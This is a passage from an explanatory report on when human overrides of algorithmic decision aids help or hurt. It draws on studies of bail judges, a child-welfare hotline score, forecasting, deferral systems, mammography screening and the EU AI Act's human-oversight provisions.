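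These judges had little chance to learn anything new about a defendant. They usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Judges who questioned defendants at length might do better, although the parole interviewers in Pennsylvania did no better.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. They overrode it no less often than the other judges and had no more experience. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in this better group, and no other background made a significant difference. Performance was fairly stable, so luck alone can't explain the differences between judges. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of her cases was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second half.

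The results for individual judges are noisy, however, so the researchers had to use a lenient cutoff, counting a judge as "high-skill" if the chance that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. The high-skill group therefore probably includes some judges who did worse than the algorithm, and the comparisons between the groups are only suggestive.

To find out what the better judges were doing, Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to imitate each group's habits by predicting the judges' decisions from the facts that the first algorithm used. The better judges did better than their imitation, so whatever led them to depart from their habits was informative. The others did worse than theirs. Most of these judges would have improved by following their habits more consistently, although Grove and Meehl had worried that persuading clinicians to make fewer exceptions might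 remove their best judgements.

Each judge saw a report containing facts that the algorithm ignored. In about 10% of cases, a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness. These factors predicted misconduct well, but the weaker judges gave them too little weight. They gave too much weight to an address in another state, which did not predict it well. They also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, they attached far more importance than the better judges did to demographic facts such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

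An aggravating factor is nearly a regime cue, because it is printed on the page, predicts misconduct and is not used in the score. The city could use past cases to check whether judges should override the algorithm when they see an aggravating factor. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which of the facts missing from the score matter, but they did not test this.

Who will take the blame may also affect whether judges override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour soon returned to normal, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient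 recommendations raised lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. One possible reason is that a judge who follows official advice to release a defendant has an excuse if the defendant commits a crime.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole, seems more favourable to overriding. It found that fewer parolees reoffended when officers supervised them more closely than a risk score recommended. But closer supervision may reduce reoffending no matter who receives it. If so, officers who chose parolees for it at random would also have seen less reoffending, and the result doesn't show that these officers knew which scores were too low.

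### A faulty score on a child-abuse hotline

Workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, came closer to selective override, though they did not know there was a failure regime. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how they decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. The score reflected the risk that the authorities would later remove a child from the home or receive another call about the family. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen called the investigation "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

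The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low. The workers still had the caller's account and could look up the family's correct entries in the administrative data system. They knew how to read those records because they had done the job before the tool arrived.

The fault allowed a test that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the scores and compare families whose displayed scores were the same but whose correct scores differed. If the workers had just followed the tool, they would have investigated these families equally often.

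| What the screen showed | Which cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 | Those that should have scored higher | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | All others | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" | All of them | 66% |
| "Mandatory" | Those wrongly labelled | 57% |

The extra investigations were worthwhile. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. As with bail, the outcome is known only for some people, here the families workers chose to investigate.

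Before the workers had the tool, they investigated 58% of the cases that deserved a mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, so they had not simply ignored it. Yet once they had the tool, they investigated these cases about equally often whatever score it displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

This doesn't prove that anyone recognised a wrong score. A worker who hears an alarming call, or reads that the county has removed a child from the family before, has good reason to investigate whether or not she doubts the score. Like most of the doctors who stopped extreme doses, she may have been judging the case rather than the aid. The children benefit either way, but her success depended on correct records and on knowing how to read them. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who have never done the job without the tool would do as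 well.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high, perhaps because a serious history in the file is easier to notice than the lack of one. They noticed these errors only among the highest scores, and even there they declined to investigate 43% of the wrongly labelled cases, compared with 34% of all "mandatory" ones. If one label in ten was wrong, only about 13% of their overrides would have involved a wrong label. The other overrides were not necessarily mistakes, because the score was only one reason to investigate, but the workers distinguished right labels from wrong ones only weakly.

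De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly short sentences for violent offences. People may thus catch an error more easily when it favours an outcome they already resist.

### Forecasts, stock and prices

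Overrides of sales forecasts are easier to judge than bail decisions, because a company usually learns how much it sold, whichever forecast it used. In 2009, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose planners could adjust a computer's predictions of demand. In three of the companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average.

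Large adjustments tended to improve forecasts the most, while small ones often made them worse. A planner who changes a forecast a lot usually has a specific reason, such as a promotion that the software doesn't know about, whereas small changes are often tinkering. Upward adjustments were also in the wrong direction more often than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

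Suppose a planner makes 80 small changes to forecasts, each adding 2 units of error, and 20 large ones, each removing 15. She removes 140 units overall, but would remove 300 if she left the 80 forecasts alone. A company could get much of this benefit by requiring a specific reason for each change. The size of a change is a less reliable guide, since a planner can also be badly wrong when making a large change, such as for a promotion.

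In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha found that letting merchants override a tool's stocking decisions reduced profits by about 6%. The overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing but did harm with mature and declining ones. A tool that learns from past sales has less data on new products, and the merchants could easily have recognised such products. If the retailer had allowed overrides only for those products, it might have kept the benefit and avoided most of the loss.

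In another field experiment, Yael Karlinsky-Shichor and Oded Netzer worked with a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. They built a model of each salesperson's pricing and showed some salespeople the prices their own models produced. This raised profits on those quotes by up to 10%, apparently because the model priced more consistently than the person it imitated. Their calculations suggested that the model was better on most quotes, but salespeople were better on unusual or complex ones.

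Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited by Angelova and colleagues, report that the hiring managers who overrode recommendations most often ended up with worse employees. One would expect the opposite if those managers had mainly been acting on valuable knowledge about the candidates.

### Blending when one should choose

A person who knows something important that the algorithm doesn't should depart from its advice by as much as that knowledge justifies, and otherwise leave the advice alone. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend instead to average the algorithm's prediction with their own. In symbols,

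final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction,

where the weight w stays about the same whether or not the person has valuable private information.

For example, suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units every week. This is right in nine weeks out of ten, but in the tenth a local festival raises sales to 160. The manager knows about the festival and correctly predicts 160 for that week, but she is too pessimistic about ordinary weeks and predicts 80. If w is 0.5, her final forecast is 130 in festival weeks, which is 30 too low, and 90 in ordinary weeks, which is 10 too low. Her average error is 12 units. It would be 6 if she always followed the algorithm, and zero if she used her own prediction in festival weeks and the algorithm's in ordinary weeks.

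Giving the algorithm a constant weight can still help when its errors and the person's partly cancel out. But the person then makes poor use of her private information, because she follows the algorithm too closely when she knows better and not closely enough when she doesn't. In the gain formula, this is like having a hit rate equal to the false-alarm rate.

In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and blending its figures with their own in this way raised their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used cut their errors by 25%. In a third, an intervention got people to start from the algorithm's figure and adjust it only for information they had and it lacked, which cut errors by 34%. This approach resembles selective override, and it doesn't require people to judge how good the algorithm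 is in general.

### Lies and confident accusations

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people decide whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each person read ten accounts, along with judgements that supposedly came from a lie-detecting AI. The researchers had scripted these judgements to be right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and told participants which rate applied to them. Participants answered on the same scale as the AI's judgements, from certain lie to certain truth.

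The better model had an AUC of 0.90 on its own, but participants who saw its judgements reached 0.76. The worse model had an AUC of 0.54 on its own, and participants who saw its judgements reached 0.57, a difference that was not statistically significant. As with the pneumonia models, these figures measure ranking, not the share of correct answers.

People departed furthest from the AI when it predicted with high confidence that an account was a lie. Loconte and colleagues suggest that participants overrated their own ability to detect lies, assumed that most people tell the truth, and were reluctant to accuse anyone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people respond too little to confident AI predictions, more because they overrate their own information than because they distrust the AI.

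Blending could produce much the same pattern. On a scale from 0 (certain lie) to 100 (certain truth), the AI's accusations averaged about 25 and its judgements of truth about 75. If participants' own views averaged 64, and they gave equal weight to the AI's view and their own, their final answers would have averaged 19.5 points above its accusations and 5.5 below its judgements of truth. The actual figures were 19.4 and 5.3. People who blend in this way move furthest from the AI's most confident judgements because those are furthest from their own opinion. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because participants never gave an answer before seeing the AI's.

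The break-even ratio explains why people's overrides reduced accuracy with the good model but not with the bad one. In an earlier study of deception that Loconte and colleagues cite, untrained judges were right about 55% of the time. If participants did as well as that, both on the accounts the AI got right and on those it got wrong, they would have to be 6.6 times as likely to override the 89% model when it was wrong as when it was right just to break even (0.89 × 0.45 ÷ (0.11 × 0.55)). With the 54% model, the ratio is just under 1, so even people who overrode it at random would lose no accuracy.

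### Why overriding helps in some studies and not others

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

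On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the tasks that Cabrera and colleagues used to test warnings. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, and together they reached 90%. On the hotel reviews, where people alone were much less accurate than the AI, the two together did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

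That may be true, but the gain formula shows that they also need less of this skill. Suppose an aid's failure regime covers 20% of cases, and the operator is 30 percentage points more accurate than the aid in those cases. She overrides the aid in 60% of them and in 30% of the other cases, so she is twice as likely to override it when she should. Whether her overrides improve overall accuracy depends on how much more accurate the aid is than she is in the other cases.

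| Aid's advantage outside the regime | Operator alone, compared with the aid | Ratio needed | Pair, compared with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 points better | 0.67 | 2.4 points better |
| 20 points | 10 points worse | 2.7 | 1.2 points worse |

In the first row, the pair also beats the operator alone, by 0.4 points. She spots the aid's failures equally well in both rows, but in the second her false alarms lose four times as many points.

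The field records fit this logic. Hotline workers could see correct records that the tool had read as zeros, so they had a large advantage where the tool failed. The planners who made large adjustments probably had a similar advantage, because they knew about events that had not yet shown up in the sales data. Most bail judges had only a few facts that the algorithm lacked, and they gave weight to the wrong ones. Even recognising the algorithm's weak cases would have helped them little, because they were no better than the algorithm at deciding those cases.

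More capable AI doesn't seem to have removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers reporting experiments on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The agents may have missed or misread some studies, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

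Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only an association across studies that differ in many other ways, but dividing the work this way means the person no longer has to work out, case by case, when to overrule the AI.

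## Letting the system flag its limits or restrict overrides

Bail judges, merchants and planners had to decide for themselves when to overrule the aid, and many decided badly. A designer can take over some of that work. The table compares five designs by what the operator still has to notice.

| Design | What the operator sees | What she still has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about the case | The recommendation, sometimes with a flag | Whether a flag matters, and any failure that raises no flag |
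| Deferral | No recommendation in some cases | Any failure among the cases the aid keeps, if she sees them at all |
| Reliability estimates | How often she and the aid are right on similar cases | Facts that the estimates leave out |
| Restricted override | The recommendation, with a list of permitted exceptions or a form | The cues on the list |
| Independent judgements | Only the case | Nothing about the aid |

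### Warnings about the case

The simplest warning is for missing data. Software can check that every field contains a value and that the value is possible, which would catch the weight of 7 kg recorded for a grown man. It also has to distinguish a missing value from a real zero. On the Allegheny County hotline, faulty queries returned zeros, and the resulting scores looked like any others. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* (Oke, 2026) proposes that clinical software should treat missing or incompatible inputs as faults, but reports no test of the complete design.

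Detecting an unfamiliar case takes more work. A common method converts each case into a list of numbers, as Mozannar's algorithm did with road photographs, and measures how far the case is from the nearest ones in the training data. The designer then picks a distance that only 1% of ordinary cases exceed, and the software warns the operator about any case beyond it. If 50 of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar and the detector finds 45 of them, it will also raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its warnings will be correct.

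The model's confidence is no substitute for this check. Suppose a model learned from patients aged 40 to 80 that risk rises with age, and calculates it as 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with s = 0.1 × (age − 60). It gives a patient of 80 a risk of 88% and a patient of 100 a risk of 98%. The second prediction is closer to certainty, although the model has no data on anyone over 80, because the formula extends the trend.

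Confidence is useful for a different purpose, which is to identify cases where the evidence points both ways. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, describe a rule based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.72, the rule applies to predictions between about 20% and 80%. The software can withhold these predictions or show them with a yellow flag.

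Neither method would catch the asthma error. The training data included asthmatic patients, so a distance check would not flag them as unfamiliar. The records also consistently showed them surviving, so the model's low risk estimates would not register as uncertain. If it gives such a patient a 3% risk of death, the entropy is only 0.19. Both methods would also miss the error in the kidney estimate for the man with wasted muscles, because his age and creatinine are both ordinary. A distance check is more likely to catch errors by the Mount Sinai X-ray model, because images from another hospital's machines may differ measurably from those it was trained on.

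A correct flag can also be useless if the operator can't predict the outcome any better than the model can, as when a loan officer has to judge whether a borrower will default. Sargeant and colleagues consider predictions of this kind, about loan default and reoffending. Their rule also assumes that the model's probabilities are right on average, which may be true for the whole population but not for each group within it. Groups with little training data tend to get more uncertain predictions, so they may receive most of the flags or unaided decisions.

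A useful flag still leaves people to decide what to do. The radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities could tell when it was unsure, but its uncertain predictions still made them less accurate. In a pilot for Xu, Lien and Höllerer's *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2023), professional annotators marked faces in video for blurring. Labels showing whether the AI was certain of each suggestion confused the annotators, and the researchers dropped the labels.

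Their main experiment, with 78 annotators, suggests another approach, choosing which kind of error the aid makes. One version of the AI suggested only faces it had detected with high confidence. The other also suggested doubtful ones, so it missed fewer faces but made more false suggestions. Annotators could delete a false suggestion with two clicks, but they had to find a missed face and draw a box around it by hand. Annotators using the second version finished faster and missed fewer faces. This approach works only if people can easily recognise false suggestions. The inexperienced readers of brain scans could not, and accepted most of the AI's false aneurysms.

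Language models could in principle flag their uncertainty or request missing information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gives a clinical model the options to answer, request more information about the patient, or pass the case to a clinician. The paper cites work by Cocchieri and colleagues showing that current models often answer even when explicitly given the option to abstain. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) concludes from the same work and a similar study that a medical model's accuracy is almost no guide to whether it abstains when it should. A hospital that buys a more accurate model therefore should not assume that it will also abstain more reliably.

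### Sending the case to whoever is likelier to be right

A warning based only on the aid's uncertainty ignores the possibility that the operator would do even worse. *Deferral* in its full form takes both into account. Let e_M(x) be the model's chance of error on case x, e_H(x) the person's chance of error, and c the cost of the person's time, measured in the same units. The system hands over the case if

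e_H(x) + c < e_M(x).

Suppose c is 0.02. If the model has a 30% chance of misreading a blurred scan and the radiologist has a 40% chance, the model keeps the scan, although its prediction is very uncertain. If the model has a 10% chance of misreading a clearer scan and the radiologist has a 4% chance, the radiologist gets it. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues proposed deferral in 2018 to make people and models together more accurate and fairer, and Mozannar and Sontag later worked out how to train the model together with the rule for handing over cases.

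Nobody knows the two error rates for a new case, so the system has to estimate them from past cases that both the person and the model have judged. Researchers have usually simulated the person's judgements. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real readings of 324 chest X-rays by radiologists who had worked both with and without an AI's help. It also added a third option, passing the case to a radiologist along with the AI's answer.

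| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with the AI's answer | 92.3% |
| Ordinary deferral | 92.0% |
| Deferral with the third option | 97.5% |

Ordinary deferral did no better than the AI alone. I would not rely on the last figure yet. The system did equally well when its only input was which of 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart, it was dealing with. Such a system can only choose one kind of reader for each finding. For most findings, radiologists who saw the AI's answer seem to have fallen between the other two readers in accuracy. If so, they were seldom the best choice, and it is hard to see how adding them could raise accuracy by more than five points. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary deferral failed because the system had too little training data. Ordinary deferral beat all the readers on two larger datasets,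 but the researchers had simulated the AI's answers and its effect on the radiologists in those datasets.

Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists into one imaginary reader, because different people had read different images, but real readers vary. In *MPD²-Router* (2026), a glaucoma study, one specialist caught 89% of cases but raised many more false alarms than a colleague, so the best person to ask depended on the patient. The same reader's performance also changes during the week. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulated a radiologist who tires over each working day and recovers less at breaks as the weekend approaches. A system that tracked these changes sent her fewer cases when she was tired, while an ordinary system kept sending her cases at nearly the same rate.

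### Mammograms and missed treatments

Some of the largest tests of a simpler form of deferral, which uses only the AI's confidence, come from breast screening. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) set two thresholds. The AI classified a mammogram as normal if its score fell below the lower threshold and raised an alert for cancer if the score exceeded the upper one. The rest went to the radiologist without the AI's assessment.

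On 82,851 mammograms from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data, radiologists caught 87.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy women. The AI alone did worse on both measures (84.6% and 91.3%). Letting the AI decide some cases and radiologists the rest raised the radiologists' figures by 2.6 and 1.0 percentage points, and the AI correctly cleared 63% of mammograms without a radiologist. An aid that is less accurate than radiologists overall can therefore improve the result if it is more accurate in the cases it decides.

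These results come from a simulation that combined past decisions. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every alert, and they included only cancers that screening had found. Vara, which developed the AI, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

Verboom and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in 2025 on 41,469 Dutch mammograms taken between 2003 and 2018, according to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading*. The AI's decision stood when it was confident, and two radiologists read the mammogram when it was not. Radiologists read 61.9% of the mammograms, and *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that cancer detection and recalls stayed close to those of ordinary double reading. Healthcare in Europe reports that, with the researchers' entropy-based measure of uncertainty,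 the AI confidently cleared only one woman whose cancer the radiologists had found at screening.

Letting an aid decide the cases it is confident about can produce very good results, but it is dangerous in known failure regimes because nobody else checks the cases where the aid is confidently wrong. A hospital that let the pneumonia model decide its most confident cases would send asthmatic patients home without a physician reading their charts. A system that learns when to defer to a physician might not help either, since if it learned from the same records, it would conclude that the model is right to rate these patients as low-risk. The hospital would have to add an exception for asthma by hand.

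The mammography studies also assume that radiologists read the remaining cases as they would have done without an AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. They treated patients with acute respiratory failure, and an AI scored the likelihood of the same three causes as in the earlier experiment on biased models. Each clinician saw three patients without the AI and then six with it. For three of those six, at least one of the AI's scores was unreliable. One group saw all the scores, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of each unreliable one.

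The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so the system withheld every wrong score and a few right ones. No real detector would do as well. On these conditions, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without the AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong scores. Hiding the scores recovered only part of that loss. Clinicians who saw the message also left significantly more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI at work.

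Before they started, these clinicians had to confirm that the message was not evidence for or against the condition. Some may still have read it as a sign that the condition was unlikely, particularly when it appeared beside a high score for something else. This would be automation bias caused by the absence of a prediction. The researchers note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients, so a hospital that adopts deferral for safety should check whether its staff have begun to miss more cases.

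### Estimating the operator's reliability too

Software can show the operator how reliable she and the aid are each likely to be on a case, instead of assigning the case to one of them. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Who Should I Trust*, where people used facts such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The software used the aid's stated confidence as the measure of its reliability. To estimate the person's reliability, it first collected her answers to a few examples and inferred the rules she seemed to follow, such as expecting managers to earn more. She could then correct those rules. For each new case, the software found similar past cases with known answers and applied her rules to them, giving more weight to the closest matches. If her rules gave the right answer in about seven out of ten, it estimated her chance of being right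 at 70%. She should then trust the aid if its confidence was 80%, but her own judgement if it was 60%.

In an experiment with 293 people, Ma and colleagues compared three uses of these estimates with designs that relied only on the aid's confidence. One displayed both numbers. Another changed the order of work, and the third changed the recommendation, both to encourage independent thought when the person was more likely than the aid to be right. All three improved people's results and led them to rely on the aid more appropriately, mainly by helping them resist wrong recommendations.

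If the estimates use the same data as the aid, they miss the same problems. The software would estimate a doctor's skill with the thin patient from other men of 70 with a creatinine of 0.8, most of whom have ordinary muscle mass. It would report that the aid does very well on such patients, giving her more reason to accept the wrong dose.

A system can also use the operator's initial answer to decide whether to offer advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had 1,096 online workers estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. In one group, the software took each worker's first estimate and showed an algorithm's estimate only if it predicted that the algorithm's would be closer to the truth. This choice was correct 74% of the time.

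| When the advice appeared | Score (1 is perfect) | Share of advice accepted | Defendants who broke the terms, but whom workers expected to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 36% |
| Always, after a first estimate | 0.770 | 31% | 42% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% | 44% |
| When the software expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% | 51% |
| Only when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72% | 38% |

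The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Workers accepted most of the advice even when it came at random, so they seem to have responded mainly to its rarity rather than its quality. If so, people will probably follow advice more readily when they see it less often, including when the advice is wrong.

Selective advice produced the best score of any method that could work in practice, but also the most missed violations. Wrong predictions that a compliant defendant would commit a violation fell from 38% of compliant defendants with constant advice to 23%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the court weighs the two errors, which the score does not take into account.

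### Lists, reasons and second checks

A hospital can also leave the recommendation as it is but permit overrides only on a written list of grounds, such as visible muscle wasting. This mainly reduces false alarms. In the earlier example, where the regime covers 5% of cases, an operator with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 15% lost 51 correct decisions in 10,000. If a list cut her false-alarm rate to 2% but also lowered her hit rate to 70%, because some patients don't quite meet the written definition, she would gain 82 correct decisions instead.

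A list of permitted grounds for overriding helps only if the grounds are specific and somebody has tested them against past cases. If it includes "patient looks unwell", it permits almost any override. A list also stops operators from correcting failures that nobody has discovered yet. A hotline worker who noticed in 2016 that the screen contradicted a family's file would have found no entry for faulty database queries. Lists are most useful for facts that only a person can see, since software can handle the other exceptions.

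A gentler option is to require a reason for each override, as hospital prescribing software often does when doctors dismiss a drug warning. This improves selection only if people abandon an override because they can't find a good reason for it. If the extra step makes them drop good and bad overrides in equal proportion, they are no more selective than before. Halving both rates in the example would halve the loss from 51 decisions to about 25, but it would also halve any gain.

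Doctors will rarely give a specific reason for an override if the menu includes one that fits every case. Suppose they can choose between "muscle wasting", "recent amputation" and "clinical judgement". The last is always true, nobody can check it, and on a busy night it takes one click. Once doctors choose it by habit, the hospital has a reason on record for every override but still doesn't know why they overrode the aid. An auditor can check a specific reason against the patient's condition. If doctors entered "muscle wasting" for 100 patients and later cystatin C tests show that creatinine had led the aid to a wrong result in 80 of them, the doctors are recognising the failure regime. If the tests show this in only 10, doctors are mostly choosing "muscle wasting" to get past the menu.

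A second check can do more if the second person really judges the case. If a colleague recognises the regime as well as the operator does and makes independent mistakes, requiring both to agree lowers the hit rate to 64% and the false-alarm rate to just over 2%. The pair then gains about 70 decisions, but this takes 1,825 checks. If the colleague approves 95% of requests without judging them, the pair loses 48 decisions, which is hardly better than having no check.

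On the Allegheny hotline, refusals of "mandatory" investigations were common and only weakly selective, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. The county's figures don't show how many more there would have been without that rule.

### Two people and an independent AI

All these designs rely on a person or software to recognise when the aid is wrong. The *hybrid confirmation tree* avoids this by having a person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides.

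*Beyond AI advice* compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets. These held more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (about 4.5 overall). For experts judging growths during colonoscopy, the gain was 2.2 points. When the AI also explained its advice, the tree still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. The three worse results all came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time and made poor tiebreakers.

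The researchers attribute the result to people's inability to tell good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with people and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. But when it disagreed and was right, they still kept their own answer 66% of the time. Someone who rejects 80% of bad advice and 66% of good advice is barely discriminating. Signal detection theory expresses this as

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted),

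where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. With 34% and 20%, d′ is about 0.4. Zero would mean no discrimination at all, and a person who accepted 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice would score about 2. People also accepted too little advice, considering that the AI was usually more accurate than they were.

The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. Per 1,000 cases, the AI disagreed with the first person in about 340 and was right in about 210 of those. On these averages, people who received advice would be right in 175 of the 340 disagreements. The tree would be right in 210, the same number as someone who always sided with the AI. The tree therefore seems to recover what people lose by resisting good advice, without adding much to the AI's own accuracy on average, although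 the results differ between datasets.

The tree was about 10 points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those averages also hold inside a known failure regime, the tree does worse than people with advice wherever the AI is right less than about 53% of the time. In the invented regime where the AI is right 40% of the time, the tree would be about 3 points less accurate.

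The tiebreakers did badly in those cases because they shared many of the AI's errors, which is less of a risk with the asthma error. If all errors are independent, and p is the accuracy of each person and a that of the AI, the tree's accuracy is

pa + p²(1 − a) + pa(1 − p).

The three terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. With the accuracies from the earlier example, the tree's accuracy is 66% inside the regime and 93% outside it, or 92.1% overall. That is higher than the 90.0% reached by the operator who recognised 80% of the regime cases with a false-alarm rate of 5%, even though nobody in the tree knows that the regime exists.

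Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show in *The hybrid confirmation tree* how much that independence matters. When the AI is better than people and everyone's errors overlap heavily, the tree is less accurate than the AI alone. Still, replacing one of three human voters with an AI raised accuracy by up to 10 points on six datasets and required 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a related procedure, without AI, that German breast screening already uses. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague.

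The tree takes more human work than advice does. The first person has to judge every case unaided, and the tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A hospital could save its most experienced doctors for the disagreements, where they also help most. People with low accuracy did 17 points better with a strong tiebreaker than with AI advice, but gained nothing with a weak one.

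The researchers assembled these trees from judgements that people had made separately, so nobody worked in one. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might guess which of them said what. The procedure also needs a choice between distinct options, such as "admit" and "send home". Two drug doses will almost never match exactly, so a hospital would first have to decide how far apart they can be before it calls in a second doctor.

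## What regulators expect of the person overriding

Most law on decision aids assumes that one person sees the recommendation and may refuse it. In the European Union, makers of high-risk AI systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them. In the United States, some clinical software is not regulated as a medical device if a professional can check the basis of its advice. Both rules treat a person's ability to oversee the system or check its advice as a safeguard, but neither sets a minimum hit rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for that person.

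### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, who develops a system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that give its expected accuracy and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. The instructions must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. "When appropriate", they must include the system's performance for particular groups and specifications for the input data. A company that knows its dosing program fails on patients with wasted muscles would have to tell the hospital.

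This duty covers failure regimes that somebody has found or could foresee, and accuracy figures alone may not reveal the others. If the pneumonia model had been tested on more records from the same hospitals, its predictions for asthmatic patients would have looked good, because those patients did survive. A table of accuracy by patient group would therefore have reassured the hospital.

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the provider must enable human overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table relates each item to a known failure regime.

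| What overseers must be able to do | How it helps with a known failure regime |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | They can learn that the regime exists |
| Remain aware of automation bias | They have a general reason for caution, but no way to pick out the cases |
| Interpret the output correctly | They may realise that a score predicts death under the usual hospital care, not at home |
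| Disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation" | They have the power to act on what they notice |
| Stop the system | They can end its use where it fails on everyone, like the X-ray model outside Mount Sinai |

Of the items on this list, monitoring for anomalies comes closest to recognising the failure regime during a case. But a kidney estimate of 95 looks normal on the screen, and an overseer who has everything on the list could still miss the thin arms under a patient's blanket, a sign that the estimate may be too high.

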